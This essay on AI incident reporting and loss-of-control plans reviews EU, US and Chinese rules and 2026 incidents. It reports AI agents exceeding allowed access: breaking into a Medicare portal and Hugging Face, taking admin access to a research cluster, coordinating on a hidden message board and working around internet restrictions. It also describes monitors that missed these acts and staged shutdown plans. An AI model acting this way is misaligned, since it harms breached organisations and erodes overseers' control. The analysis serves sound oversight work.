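Governments have so far concentrated on making developers report incidents. The European Union's code of practice gives them two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A developer that does not sign the code must show by other means that it meets the binding rules of the EU's AI Act. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the deadlines start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, and the reports go to the authorities, not the public.

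California's law allows companies 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's allows 72 hours for safety incidents, according to Zhang and colleagues. They also report that in February 2025 China's national emergency plan listed AI security among the dangers to monitor, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide for companies that offer generative AI. It sets out ten categories of incident, four levels of severity, and steps for preparation, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues still consider China's preparations for a catastrophe underdeveloped.

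### Plans for losing control

Reporting an incident is much easier than stopping an AI system that its developer can no longer control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that developers' safety frameworks had no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also found that governments and companies had no common framework for analyzing a loss of control. They recommended agreeing on a definition of the term, considering compulsory reports, preparing ways to contain a model quickly and holding regular exercises. These recommendations are sensible, but they describe what a plan would need more than they provide one.

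*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposed specific measures in three classes. Class 0 measures affect no more than a single data center. In Class 1, the authorities would shut down groups of data centers, cut network connections and disable robots. In Class 2, they would cut off electricity and shut down factories, accepting one catastrophe to prevent a worse one.

Gruetzemacher wants automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading in a crash, for accidents such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow. If an AI deliberately resisted control, officials would take increasingly severe steps, with more senior people authorizing each one. They would keep the measures in place until they verified that the threat was gone, because a hidden copy of the AI might start up again.

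Gruetzemacher left detection and verification out of the framework, which is a large omission because a circuit breaker needs a detector to trigger it. Stock exchanges can halt trading because everyone can see how far prices have fallen, but AI has no agreed measurement of this kind. Class 2 would require very confident verification, which Gruetzemacher concedes may not come quickly. Officials might therefore have to decide on uncertain evidence whether to disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people.

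Even so, the paper is not a fantasy document, because Gruetzemacher does not promise success and accepts that in some cases regaining control would be impossible and no response would help. The paper therefore recommends work that governments could begin now, such as giving people a physical way to shut down power plants quickly and making food and medicine supplies more robust. But if a government adopted the Class 2 measures and told the public it was ready, its plan could fairly be called a fantasy document.

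| Plan | Trigger | Who acts | Powers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident, by type of harm | Developer reports to EU and national authorities | Since August 2026, the European Commission can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers | 2, 5 or 15 days from awareness |
| California law | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Large developers report to the state | The report lets the state begin an emergency response | 24 hours |
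| China's technical guide | Ten categories, four levels of severity | Companies offering generative AI | Guidance only | Act "swiftly" |
| Somani and colleagues | None agreed | Developers and governments | Recommendations only | None |
| Gruetzemacher | Loss of control, in three classes | Automatic switches, or officials at rising levels | Up to shutting off electricity, if governments agreed | Immediate for automatic switches |

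The European powers in the table come from The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

### Ninety-two days

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

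OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email a day and a half later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

That makes 92 days in all: up to 54 before OpenAI recorded the breach, at least 29 more before it told the agency, and 9 inside the Australian government. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had read patients' records. But Services Australia could not repair a weakness it didn't know about, so other intruders could have used it for nearly three months. The prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

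A deadline like Europe's would have helped only a little. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within five days of recording the breach, the prime minister's office would have known after about 68 days instead of 92. A deadline that starts when a developer becomes aware of a breach cannot shorten the time before that, and may give the developer a small reason not to look hard for breaches.

Anthropic was also slow to detect and report a less serious incident. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

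| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Payment from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | September | – |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July |
| False police tip | July | Within about two months | About two months later |

### The alert of 27 June

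OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in much faster, but it had missed several chances to prevent it. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Staff on call traced the activity to a test of hacking skills and advised that the test did not need to stop.

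On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the software service, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it with the known gaps closed, and let the tests resume on 7 July. The next day the agents found another way onto the internet, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed its agents' involvement only after the attack was over and the FBI knew about it, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after a new alert on 19 July. In those hours, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

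OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI already had an incident-response plan, and on 28 May it had published a governance framework for regulators, but neither ensured that what one team had seen in May reached the people making decisions in July. The problem resembles one at Grenfell Tower, where operators knew how many trapped people had called and the commander did not.

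OpenAI is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its plan. It will specify which behavior requires an alarm, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or allow work to resume. These are the right subjects because the failures of June and July largely concerned who was informed and who had the authority to decide.

### Closing the door to the internet

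Both companies also made such incidents less likely by restricting internet access. OpenAI blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thought the effects of these actions were minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

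Like the tugs that now accompany tankers out of Valdez, these precautions do not depend on a fast response. However, they make tests less realistic. The UK's AI Security Institute had switched on internet access in one of its own hacking tests so that agents could work more like human attackers, according to OpenAI. Some agents acted outside the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. Two of the 19 events that came to light involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another company's.

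OpenAI also began publishing cases of misbehavior in September. It had been under pressure to do so because it confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported it, though some employees had known for weeks (Nolan, 2026). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) says that the scheme is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep cases to itself. But the scheme does cover some cases that the law may miss. The Next Web pointed out that an abandoned wiki full of agents' messages fits none of the European reporting categories.

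By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had found or disclosed them only months later. The latest case, from 6 October, was public within ten days. This may be a sign of better monitoring, but it is weak evidence, because any October cases that took months to find could not yet have been on the list.

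### Treating an agent as an intruder

Planners for AI incidents borrow heavily from cybersecurity. The steps Gruetzemacher describes closely follow the standard American guide to handling computer break-ins. Some of these methods do suit AI incidents. OpenAI's responders knew how to isolate machines, cancel stolen credentials and preserve evidence, and on 5 and 6 July they did most of this within about a day.

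After an ordinary break-in, defenders shut the intruder out and repair the gap. OpenAI repaired the gap but then restarted the agents that had broken in, because they were its own and it wanted the test results.

The test also still contained the tasks that had caused the trouble. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the break-in. Removing those tasks or stopping the models might have prevented the break-in, but a security team trained to look for holes in software would not naturally think of either.

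Andrea Brennen of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, recommends in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it. The plan covers what to do with the system during the weeks it may take to find out why it failed. If OpenAI had applied this rule to its tests, the tests might have stayed off after 5 July. Brennen also cites an analysis of 169 AI incidents up to 2021, in which 95 percent were unintentional and involved no attacker. The sample is old, but it suggests that a plan designed around attackers would miss most of what goes wrong.

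### Exercises and small incidents

In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute tabletop exercise in which participants decide what to do about a failing AI system but, as in other tabletops, don't have to stop a real one. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos while officials are relying on it to judge a video with serious diplomatic consequences.

International practice is less developed. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found particularly clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries, so at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Some countries may have arrangements that are not public, but an alert system is of little use to other countries if they do not know it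 exists.

OpenAI and Anthropic made their 2026 changes in response to real incidents, which are common. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists a consultants' report of August 2025 with allegedly invented citations as incident 1193 and the Medicare breach as incident 1707, so the database added roughly 500 incidents in about a year. Some incidents are very small, such as one ABC News reported in August 2026, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Australia's cybersecurity agency published advice based on the case the next day (ASD, 2026).

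Developers can use small incidents to learn how to notice misbehavior, warn the victim and decide who may stop a test. This is closer to the experience of Bangladesh's cyclone volunteers than to that of nuclear-war planners, who never had such practice.

Small incidents are less useful as preparation for a catastrophe. Alyeska could contain a small leak at its dock but not the Exxon Valdez spill. Similarly, a company that has learned to stop one test that goes wrong has not practiced shutting down data centers in several countries while an AI resists. The five questions therefore need separate answers for the two kinds of plan.

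| Question | Plans for small incidents | Plans for a loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone done it at this scale? | Yes, often | No |
| Do the people and equipment exist? | Mostly, but monitoring missed cases for months | Perhaps for one data center |
| Do the assumptions include bad conditions? | Only partly, since reporting deadlines assume that the developer has noticed | Yes, including hidden copies and an AI that fights back |
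| Have exercises or failures changed the plan? | Yes, after Hugging Face | There is little evidence of it |
| Can people act without negotiating? | Not clearly in July 2026, and OpenAI is rewriting the rules | Nobody has settled who could order the largest shutdowns |

### The Paris Call

An American company's agent broke into an Australian government portal, and the warning arrived in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Governments and developers have begun to address this problem. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not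 sign.

Alerts would be more useful if every government named an office that answers at any hour and every developer knew how to reach it. Without a deadline, a company could wait as long as OpenAI did over Medicare and still say it had kept its promise.
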